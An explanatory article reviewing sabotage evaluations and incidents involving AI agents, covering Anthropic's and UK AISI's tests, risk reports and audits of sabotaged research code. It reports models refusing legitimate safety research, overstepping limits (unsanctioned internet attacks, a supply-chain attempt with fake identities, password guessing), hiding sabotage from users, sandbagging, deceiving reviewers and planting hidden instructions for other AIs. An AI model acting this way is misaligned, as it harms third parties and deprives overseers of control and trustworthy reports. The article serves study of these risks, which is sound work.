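In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which an AI model planted flaws and tried to escape notice. In the Zurich experiments, no saboteur had tried to hide the flaws. Researchers call tests like Anthropic's sabotage evaluations.

*Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes four tests of whether a model can slip bugs into code, steer people towards bad decisions, hide dangerous abilities from its testers, or weaken the oversight of other models. Anthropic ran them on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has since released much stronger models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

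### A game that only lasting flaws can win

In the code test, an attacker model tries to sneak bugs into a program, and a defender model reviews its work. The attacker wins only if it plants several bugs that have serious consequences, stay in the code for two simulated weeks, and don't look suspicious enough to prompt a closer inspection. Anthropic chose these conditions because a bug that has little effect, or that the defender finds quickly, reveals little about the danger.

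Under the two-week rule, an attacker whose bugs passed the first review would still lose if someone found them on the tenth day. In the formula for the billing program, the bugs have to survive both the review (r) and the daily chance of discovery afterwards (h). They don't need a trigger, however, so the game measures how long flaws go undetected, not how well a model can hide a logic bomb.

Two weeks is also less time than the XZ and SolarWinds Orion backdoors lasted. At the illustrative h of 0.005, a flaw that has passed review has a 93% chance of lasting another 14 days, so most of the difficulty would be in passing review.

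The attacker won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more capable reviewer. Anthropic had given the attacker several advantages, and concluded that neither figure was a strong sign of current danger.

The attacker wins only if several bugs survive, so these figures don't directly give the catch rate for a single bug. Suppose three bugs must survive, and each does so independently with probability s. The attacker then wins with probability s³, so each bug survives 46% of the time at a 10% win rate and 22% of the time at a 1% win rate. On these assumptions, the better reviewer would raise the catch rate per bug from 54% to 78%, a much smaller change than the tenfold drop in wins suggests. If finding one bug leads the defender to the others, the bugs tend to survive or fail together, and the catch rates per bug would be closer to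 90% and 99%. The difference matters for a saboteur who needs only one flaw, because its chance of success depends on the catch rate for a single bug.

### When reviewers improve faster than saboteurs

The drop from 10% to 1% is encouraging for a company that can choose which model reviews its code. If each generation of models improves more as a reviewer than as a saboteur, sabotage will succeed less and less often. But Anthropic's comparison shows only the effect of a better reviewer, not how much of that effect a better saboteur would reverse.

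A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. The stronger defender cut the attacker's odds of winning from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, a factor of 11. Suppose that every new generation of reviewers does the same, while every new generation of saboteurs multiplies the odds by a factor of its own:

| Saboteur's gain per generation | At the start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
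| 5 times the odds | 10% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 11 times | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 15 times | 10% | 13% | 17% | 22% |

Only the factor of 11 comes from Anthropic's test, and nothing guarantees that later generations of reviewers would repeat it.

A company could also lose the advantage through its choice of reviewer. It might check its newest model's code with an older model, either to save money or because it trusts the older one more. In the second row of the table, a saboteur one generation ahead of its reviewer would win 55% of the time instead of 10%. If the company has the newest model review its own code, the reviewer may overlook the same things the author did, or share the author's goals and let the sabotage through.

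A win rate also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to nearly everything would beat almost any attacker in the game.

### Dishonest overseers and hidden abilities

In the oversight test, the reviewer is the saboteur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to grade how harmful conversations between a user and another model were. Anthropic secretly asked it to rate them all as harmless without arousing the suspicion of a third model, which monitored the process in place of a human. Claude lowered the scores, but the third model also became more suspicious. Anthropic thought future models might do better if they could write subtly flawed assessments and choose the right moment to cheat.

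The test for hidden abilities concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can. A model that sandbags can pass a safety test and show its full abilities later, for example when a particular phrase appears in its instructions. Anthropic trained a model to behave this way, and it performed at 36.1% of its usual level during a test of dangerous abilities. Further safety training raised the figure to 95.6%. This largely undid the sandbagging, but the researchers had built the behaviour themselves and knew it was there.

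### Advice that people did not check

Anthropic also tested whether a model could mislead people directly. Participants made fictional business decisions based on more information than they could absorb without an AI model's help. Anthropic told some models to steer people towards the wrong decision without appearing suspicious, and these models varied in how aggressively they did so. A control model did not try to influence anyone. Participants rated how suspicious the model's behaviour seemed.

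People who worked with the most aggressive model were less likely to make the correct decision, but they also became more suspicious of it. The subtler models had no statistically significant effect, though the experiment was small and could easily have missed a modest one.

Many participants noticed the sabotage attempt, some of them while checking the model's work, but others seemed to accept its advice without scepticism. Anthropic therefore suggested that apathy or too much trust, rather than skilful manipulation, might explain the wrong decisions. If so, a saboteur needs less skill than the result seems to imply, as long as some people don't check its work. The average rise in suspicion is also not very reassuring if the people who became suspicious were not the ones who followed the advice.

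The harm in this test works like the contractor's false report on the water pipes. A warning like the one that helped the Zurich code reviewers might have made participants more careful, but they still could not have read all the material themselves.

### Can a model sabotage, and would it?

All four tests measure whether a model can sabotage work unnoticed (capability). They can't measure whether it would do so unasked (propensity), because Anthropic had instructed or trained the models to misbehave. In 2025 Anthropic described its earlier evaluations as checks of a model's "propensity" for sabotage, but that word doesn't fit tests in which the researchers supplied the harmful goal.

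To estimate the risk, multiply the rate at which a model attempts sabotage by the rate at which its attempts succeed. Suppose a coding model tries to plant a harmful flaw in one task out of 10,000 and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Over a million tasks, it makes 100 attempts and succeeds in ten. A model that very rarely attempts sabotage can therefore still cause harm if it does enough work. But the 90 failures give the company many chances to notice that something is wrong, provided that it treats them as possible sabotage and doesn't simply correct the code.

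By 2025 Anthropic considered its first evaluations too limited, because models had begun to carry out long, multi-step tasks on their own. In June it introduced SHADE-Arena, a suite of tests in which a model must complete a harmful side task during ordinary work while another model monitors it. When the best monitor was set to catch 80% of the side tasks, it also flagged more than 20% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 contained sabotage, a reviewer with those rates would raise about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

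To study propensity, researchers have to watch what models do without being told to sabotage. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These cases show that current models sometimes do such things in simulations, but not how often. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more systematically for unprompted sabotage.

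### How Anthropic argues that the risk is limited

Since October 2025, Anthropic has used such tests as one part of a longer written argument. The first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models that the company had deployed by that summer. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions, which conflict with what the model's developers or users want, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

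This rating covers only catastrophes. If a model slipped a two-euro surcharge into a customer's billing program, that would be delayed sabotage, but it would hardly affect the rating. A low rating therefore doesn't mean a customer can skip reviewing AI-written code.

One way sabotage could lead to catastrophe, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), is for a model to put backdoors into code that future misaligned models can use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* lists other pathways from a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, including poisoning the data used to train future models, manipulating important experiments, and doing safety research less well than the model could. Poisoned training data could plant a flaw in a later model.

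Several of these resemble Carlsmith's examples of early undermining, and the backdoors have the same weakness because a later model may not share the saboteur's goals. A backdoor also has to survive people's changes to the surrounding code until that model can use it.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its argument on eight claims. The first, which tests like SHADE-Arena address, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next three are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm on average, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.

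Two further claims are about safeguards. Anthropic thinks the safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment were known or limited to certain contexts, but calls this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were unknown and present across a model's behaviour. The remaining claims are that the company has considered the relevant threats well enough, and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

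The safeguards are weakest against severe, general misalignment, so the argument relies heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" from its experience with earlier models, and reaches the same conclusion from its tests of the current ones. Its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment and its examination of the training it actually used support only "somewhat unlikely".

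Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 4, and each reason cuts them to a third. Four independent reasons bring the odds down to 1 to 324. If all four share the same flaw, they count as one reason, and the odds are 1 to 12. The reasons could share a flaw if models can tell a test from real use, since both earlier and current models could then have behaved well because they were being tested. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

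Anthropic's safeguards against hidden flaws in code include the ordinary step of reviewing proposed changes before anyone merges them into the main program. Anthropic also restricts what its models can access while they work and runs automated monitoring on records of that work afterwards. The monitoring can find signs of sabotage that don't appear in the finished code. These measures cover Anthropic's internal use of its models, which the company considers a more likely source of catastrophe than its customers' use.

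### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's rating has changed over time, but so has the wording. Earlier reports and system cards (documents that accompany each new model) refer to sabotage, while later ones refer to misalignment more generally.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
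| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Several, including the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |

The rating for Mythos Preview rose slightly after Anthropic observed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had also actively obscured what they did. Anthropic did not think this made significantly harmful actions much more likely.

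Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, kept the rating at "very low". In SHADE-Arena and a similar test, LinuxArena, the model was somewhat better at acting covertly than some recent models, but worse than Mythos Preview. Monitoring of the model's use within the company found attempts to get around restrictions or gain access illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. In one case, an early version that had accidentally logged itself out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that the model did such things to finish its assigned tasks, and found no sandbagging or long-running deception.

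Opus 5 also showed some signs of recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic tried to counter this by using its own code and real work sessions in its assessment, choosing sessions that would have given the model a good opportunity to undermine the company. Anthropic thought the problem was unlikely to have affected its overall conclusions much.

Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. The August report then raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after these disclosures. Anthropic had not found a model committing sabotage, and it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 carries over the August rating, so that model did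 not cause the change.

In these incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents were not delayed sabotage, and they matter here mostly because of how long one of them went undetected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the first three after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search mistakenly omitted a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

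Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Nobody noticed the January incident for about seven months, even though the models had made no apparent effort to hide a delayed payload and the transcripts recorded what they did.

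### What outside reviewers could check

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments from the start. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

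METR (2026) also agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it had more reservations. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. METR reviewed both the original report and a revised version, and advised readers to use its review of the original.

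A few weeks without a discovered incident are reasonable evidence that a model doesn't misbehave openly and often, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't planted delayed sabotage. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the model had planted something harmful, and a 0.5% chance each day that someone would discover it if it had. After five weeks without a discovery, the chance that the model planted something falls only to about 0.84%. If the sabotage would be in code that nobody looks at, that chance doesn't fall at all.

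METR published its review in March 2026, two months after the incident with the early version of the same model. Anthropic did not discover that incident until August. METR's statement that there had been "no major incidents" was about public use, so an incident in a test did not make it wrong, but the statement meant only that nobody knew of any major incidents.

METR had less material when it reviewed the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have redacted their text or prevented its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed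 from the evidence it presented, but they would have needed the code and transcripts to find a hidden flaw that Anthropic had missed.

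## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models choose to sabotage

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives a model a research task that the model could quietly sabotage, then checks whether it did. Unlike Anthropic in its 2024 tests, AISI does not tell or train the model to misbehave.

AISI published early results on three Claude models in November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full and adds OpenAI's GPT-5 to the models tested. In every task, the tested model helps change, improve or monitor an AI model's behaviour. If it sabotaged this work, the harm would come later, when people relied on the result.

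### A simulated AI company

The tested model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulates everything around it, including the user's messages and the output of any command the assistant runs. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, but it often produced unrealistic scenes with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output, so they imitated the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

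They built the scenarios by varying four features:

- The purpose of the research. Some projects concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. Others had ordinary aims, such as improving its mathematics.
- The activity, such as writing training examples, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor to watch a model in use.
- Whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one.
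- Whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

In one combination, Claude would write training examples meant to weaken its own self-preservation. It could sabotage the project by writing examples that have little effect.

In most scenarios, the simulating model also had instructions to tempt the assistant to "sneakily sabotage the task, without the user noticing". It had to do this by persuading the assistant that the task was against its interests, without provoking a refusal. This pressure makes the test harder to pass, but it may also make the scenario look more like a test.

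### No confirmed sabotage, but many refusals

An AI grader was given notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, and it flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and judged all of them false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out sabotage in these cases, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

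The grader's detection rate for real sabotage is unknown because the researchers had no transcripts containing any to test it on. A grader that missed subtle sabotage would also have found none.

The simulation also ends when the task ends, so if the assistant had written code that misbehaves next January, the grader could have found the trigger only by reading the code, like the engineers who checked the billing program.

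Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused outright to do the safety research. They objected, for example, that a model should be able to report wrongdoing, or that an AI system should not help to train itself. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help AISI staff format some of the scenario descriptions. Open refusal differs from sabotage because the user knows at once that the work has not been done, but it also leaves less finished work to check for sabotage.

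### Taking over work that is already sabotaged

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026, reports tests of newer models in a larger suite of 297 scenarios, which the models had to complete without human help. The models were pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so this result is based on more completed work than the earlier one.

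AISI also added a continuation test, in which the tested model takes over work that already shows an intent to sabotage. Another model generates a realistic record of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning and actions behind it. AISI cuts this record off partway through and gives it to the tested model as the history of that model's own task. The tested model can then point out and correct the problem, or continue the sabotage.

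AISI also checked whether models reasoned about sabotage but presented their work to the user as harmless. The last column shows how often this happened among cases where the model continued the sabotage and the inherited record included reasoning about it.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Hid it from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
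| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |

Mythos Preview differs from the older models more than the first column shows. If the shares in the last column held for all continued sabotage, Mythos Preview would hide sabotage in about 45 of every 1,000 tasks it took over, and Opus 4.6 in about two. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

A model in real use may never inherit such a record, although it could at a company where several models work on the same project. AISI therefore treats the test as less direct evidence than the unprompted scenarios. It is also unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

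Delayed sabotage depends partly on how successors behave, because code that lies dormant for months will probably pass to another worker, and each honest successor might discover it. Redwood Research argued that an early schemer keeps its influence only if later models are willing to further its goals. The continuation test suggests a weaker requirement, since a successor might continue the sabotage it finds even if it does not share the goal behind it.

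### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues measured it partly by searching the models' output, and their reasoning where available, for mentions of a test. Without extended reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With extended reasoning, the figures rose to 17.1% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but AISI could not read its reasoning.

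These percentages don't measure how often the models believed they were in a test. They include passing remarks, after which the models often treated the scenario as real. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Souly and colleagues therefore also asked the Claude models directly to tell simulated use from real use. The researchers collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for their own work, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed each model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. So on everyday tasks, the models could barely tell the simulated environment from the real one.

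The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. The models often noted that these tasks were unusually sensitive and important, and took this as evidence that they were being tested. In the April follow-up, every model could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked.

Better simulation may not stop models from suspecting a test, because the task itself raises the suspicion. Souly and colleagues argue that the results could still be representative, since a model given an equally sensitive task in real use should have the same suspicion. This holds only if the model has no other way to tell whether it is being tested. An assistant that has worked in a company's systems for months might find plenty of evidence that they are real.

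### Why a patient saboteur would also pass

A model that breaks rules to finish a task will probably do so in ordinary use as well as in tests, so users are likely to run into the problem even if a test misses it. But a model that delays its sabotage behaves well in the test, and its later work looks sound until the sabotage is triggered.

A simple model shows how much a clean result depends on evaluation awareness. Let a be the share of scenarios in which the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, and let s be the rate at which it would sabotage the others. If the scenarios are independent and the graders miss nothing, the chance of a clean result over n scenarios is

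P(clean) = (1 − (1 − a)s)^n

For a model that would sabotage 5% of tasks it believed to be real, 297 scenarios give the following results:

| Share of tests recognised (a) | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 99% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% |

Such a saboteur would almost certainly be caught if models recognised tests only as often as they mentioned them, even at Sonnet 4.5's highest rate of 36.3%, but it would probably pass if they recognised tests as reliably as they did when asked. AISI's results do not show which is closer to the truth. The 5% is also only an illustration, and a model that sabotaged one task in 10,000 would have a 97% chance of passing even if it never recognised a test.

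A saboteur can also hold back whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested, which makes *a* equal to 100% however realistic the tests are. Realistic tests still help, because the saboteur then also has to hold back in real work that might be a test. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage only when it was highly confident of not being caught, or in response to a trigger they had not tested. They suggest trying harder to elicit such behaviour while keeping the scenarios realistic.

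Nobody can therefore tell from the finished work alone whether a clean result only reflects the model's caution. A model's written reasoning may help. In the continuation test, AISI found Mythos Preview's hidden sabotage by comparing its reasoning with what it told the user. But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the reasoning.

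*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's audits. One person and an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless models. Anthropic had not trained the three saboteurs to conceal their behaviour, so the result does not show that an audit would catch a model that hides its intentions and waits to act.

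A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, often because they were overeager and role-played too enthusiastically. Sabotage fell close to zero when the scenarios were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. Greater realism should have raised the rate if Gemini had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, so the drop is some evidence that it wasn't. However, a model that sabotages only on a specific trigger would also have scored close to zero.

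The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only during later, monitored use inside the company. A 24-hour review before wider internal use was too short to test the long-running work that worried Anthropic most.

### The maintainer who refused the code

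In July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models, each of which had to break into a simulated network. The unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

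AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. AISI says these faults don't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

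In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that the real target depends on. It proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The Record reports that the maintainers had no connection to the test. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

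This checkpoint review of real sabotage by an AI agent worked without any warning that such a test was under way. It is only one case, however, and AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several attempts. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test lasted from 25 to 28 July, whereas the XZ attacker spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust.

AISI noticed later than the maintainer did. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

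AISI could not determine how far the agent understood that its targets were real. According to Digital Health Insights, the agent repeatedly weighed whether it was in a simulation. Suspecting a test might have made real harm seem acceptable to it, whereas the worry in the research scenarios is that this suspicion makes a model behave well.

AISI reported no date trigger or dormant payload. The malicious code was meant to help the agent finish its current task, so a delay would have served no purpose. Two other actions did involve some delay. The agent planted hidden instructions that would take effect only if another AI system read and followed them, and it left accounts and materials that agents in later runs found and used. A reviewer who looked only at the finished task would have missed both.

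### Astra's attacks in simulation

AISI then studied similar behaviour in a simulation, where no real people were at risk. In September 2026, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI explicitly limited the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

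Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. The reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on its agents to ask before doing something risky therefore needs someone to answer them.

The 29.2% depends on the strictness of the simulated reviewer as well as on Astra's willingness to attack. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how Astra deceived the simulated reviewer into approving the code, whereas the real maintainer had refused in July. A stricter simulated reviewer would have lowered the rate of completed attacks without making Astra any less willing to try. AISI said the main limitation of the results was that Astra was aware of the simulation, but thought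 Astra might attempt the same thing outside one.

OpenAI's own tests had more favourable results. In a simulation of 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. Both sets of results can be true because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI built its test around a situation that might provoke an attack. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are meant to block this behaviour.

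As far as the published accounts show, the simulated attacks did not involve delayed sabotage either. Astra made harmless contributions first, but only to win the reviewer's approval, so the delay came before acceptance.

AISI concluded that information from past incidents helps evaluators find related failures, but that finding new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem. Delayed sabotage by an AI model is one of these new kinds. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. Evaluators who want to test for a dormant payload therefore have no confirmed case to base a scenario on.

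## Auditors searching sabotaged AI research code

Sabotaged research needs no trigger to delay its harm. The code runs and the paper reads well, and the harm comes only when somebody acts on the result. In AI safety, a sabotaged paper might falsely report that a defence stops an attack. A company that believes the paper will rely on the defence, and will discover that it fails only if someone repeats the experiment or carries out the attack.

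Researchers who want to test whether auditors would catch sabotaged research code have to produce the sabotage themselves. AISI has seen no cases of a model sabotaging safety research unprompted. GPT-6 Astra did less of the work when OpenAI presented a task as safety research, but IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the company found no evidence of a strategy behind this.

### Nine codebases and eleven sabotaged versions

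In April 2026, Redwood Research published Auditing Sabotage Bench, a benchmark built from the code behind nine AI safety papers. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), it contains 11 sabotaged versions of that code. In each, a small change reverses one of the paper's main findings but keeps its described method the same. In one case, a correlation hidden across the data files raised a model's accuracy on a reasoning task from 0% to 12.9%.

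An auditor receives one paper with its code, and the benchmark scores the auditor in two ways. The first score, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a sabotaged project gets a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Suppose an auditor puts the probability of sabotage at 70% and 40% for two sabotaged projects, and at 50% and 20% for two honest ones. Of the four possible pairs of one sabotaged and one honest project, the auditor ranks three correctly and one wrongly (40% against 50%), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect auditor scores 1.

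The second score, the top-1 fix rate, is the share of sabotaged items for which the auditor's first-choice repair is correct. An auditor can do well on one score and badly on the other, for example by detecting that something is wrong without finding it.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could run experiments on the code, was the best AI auditor, with an AUROC of 0.77 and a top-1 fix rate of 42%. The 31 human auditors, who had two hours and help from AI models, scored 0.68 and 38%. With only 11 sabotaged versions, this gap could easily be due to chance. Even Gemini missed the right fix more than half the time, and it would rank an honest codebase as more suspicious than a sabotaged one in about 23% of pairs.

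The models may also have had an unfair advantage. The papers were public, so a model could have been trained on them and memorized the true results. That would make its audit much easier than an audit of new research, where the right answer isn't known in advance.

### Auditing whole projects

Shenoy and colleagues, most of them also at Redwood, removed that advantage by using ten research questions that nobody had answered yet. They also gave the saboteur more freedom. In Auditing Sabotage Bench, the saboteur changed existing code, but a saboteur who carries out a whole project can also decide what to measure, which methods to try and what to leave out of the report.

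A human researcher played the saboteur, because current models can't do all of this work on their own. The researcher first answered each question honestly, then redid most of the projects, aiming to change the main conclusion. This produced 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones, which contained 33 planted flaws. Seventeen of the flaws were major, meaning the conclusion would be seriously distorted unless an auditor corrected them.

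The 25 human auditors did 104 audits, spending 90 minutes of active work on each. Shenoy and colleagues told them that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditors could see the report, the code and a log of file changes and commands. They also received two AI-written audits, could run experiments without a spending limit, and could use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026. The AI auditors worked alone and couldn't run experiments.

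| Auditor | AUROC | Planted flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |

The human auditors' AUROC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance. Their median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The average squared error of their estimates was slightly higher than if they had answered 50% every time. After each audit, they were told whether the project was sabotaged, but those who did several audits showed no clear improvement.

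The three AI models in the table probably identified flaws better than the people did, but the study is too small to be sure. Fable 5.1 led by 14 percentage points in full identifications, with an interval from −6 to +34. The models had fewer tools than the people, but all three were also newer than or different from Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant that wrote the audits the people received. The study therefore compares two ways of organising an audit and doesn't separate the ability of people from that of models.

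Several short audits together found more than a single long audit. Shenoy and colleagues combined the best diagnoses from three people working for 30 minutes each, giving half credit for partial ones, and the group scored 39% on the major flaws. One person working for 90 minutes scored 25%. But the calculation assumes that somebody can pick out the correct diagnoses. On the sabotaged projects, 195 of the 259 suggestions that came with a confidence rating matched none of the planted flaws, and the auditors were only slightly more confident in their correct suggestions.

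### Wrong code is easier to catch than a poor choice

The auditors in Auditing Sabotage Bench usually caught logic errors, such as faulty code or mathematics, but rarely caught questionable design choices, such as an unsuitable setting, prompt or dataset. Omissions, where a paper left out a crucial choice, were the hardest to detect.

A logic error makes the code do something other than what the paper claims, so an auditor can find it by comparing the two. Code with a poor design choice matches the paper's description and, like the weak cryptographic programs in Wheeler's collection, does exactly what it appears to do. To find the flaw, the auditor needs to know what a competent researcher would have done instead. An omission is even harder to find because there is no line of code to question.

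In one of Shenoy and colleagues' projects, an omission led to a false conclusion. The project tested whether an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in a model by supplying some of its training data, even if the defender filtered the data. In the honest version, one form of the attack survived filtering. The sabotaged version never tried that form and reported that strict filtering defeated the attack. Its descriptions of the experiments it did run could all be accurate. Only one of four human auditors fully identified what was missing.

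In a second sabotaged version of the project, the researcher tried to plant the behaviour with a method that didn't work. One of three auditors identified the unsuitable method, yet still thought the project was more likely honest than sabotaged. This auditor could have helped correct the result but would not have raised an alarm about the researcher.

Sabotaged design choices are sometimes easy to find. In a project on predicting the effects of training, all five human auditors noticed within their first half hour that a training setting was much too low. The saboteur had accidentally drawn attention to it by running a late comparison, expecting no real difference, but a higher setting did clearly better.

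Finding that flaw didn't lead any of the five to the other two major flaws in the project. An auditor who corrects the first serious problem and stops may therefore approve a project that is still sabotaged.

### Honest research can look suspicious

Oddities in the honest code were the main cause of false alarms in Auditing Sabotage Bench. Research code often contains abandoned experiments, unexplained settings and quick fixes because researchers change their ideas as they work. An auditor looking for sabotage can mistake any of these for deliberate tampering.

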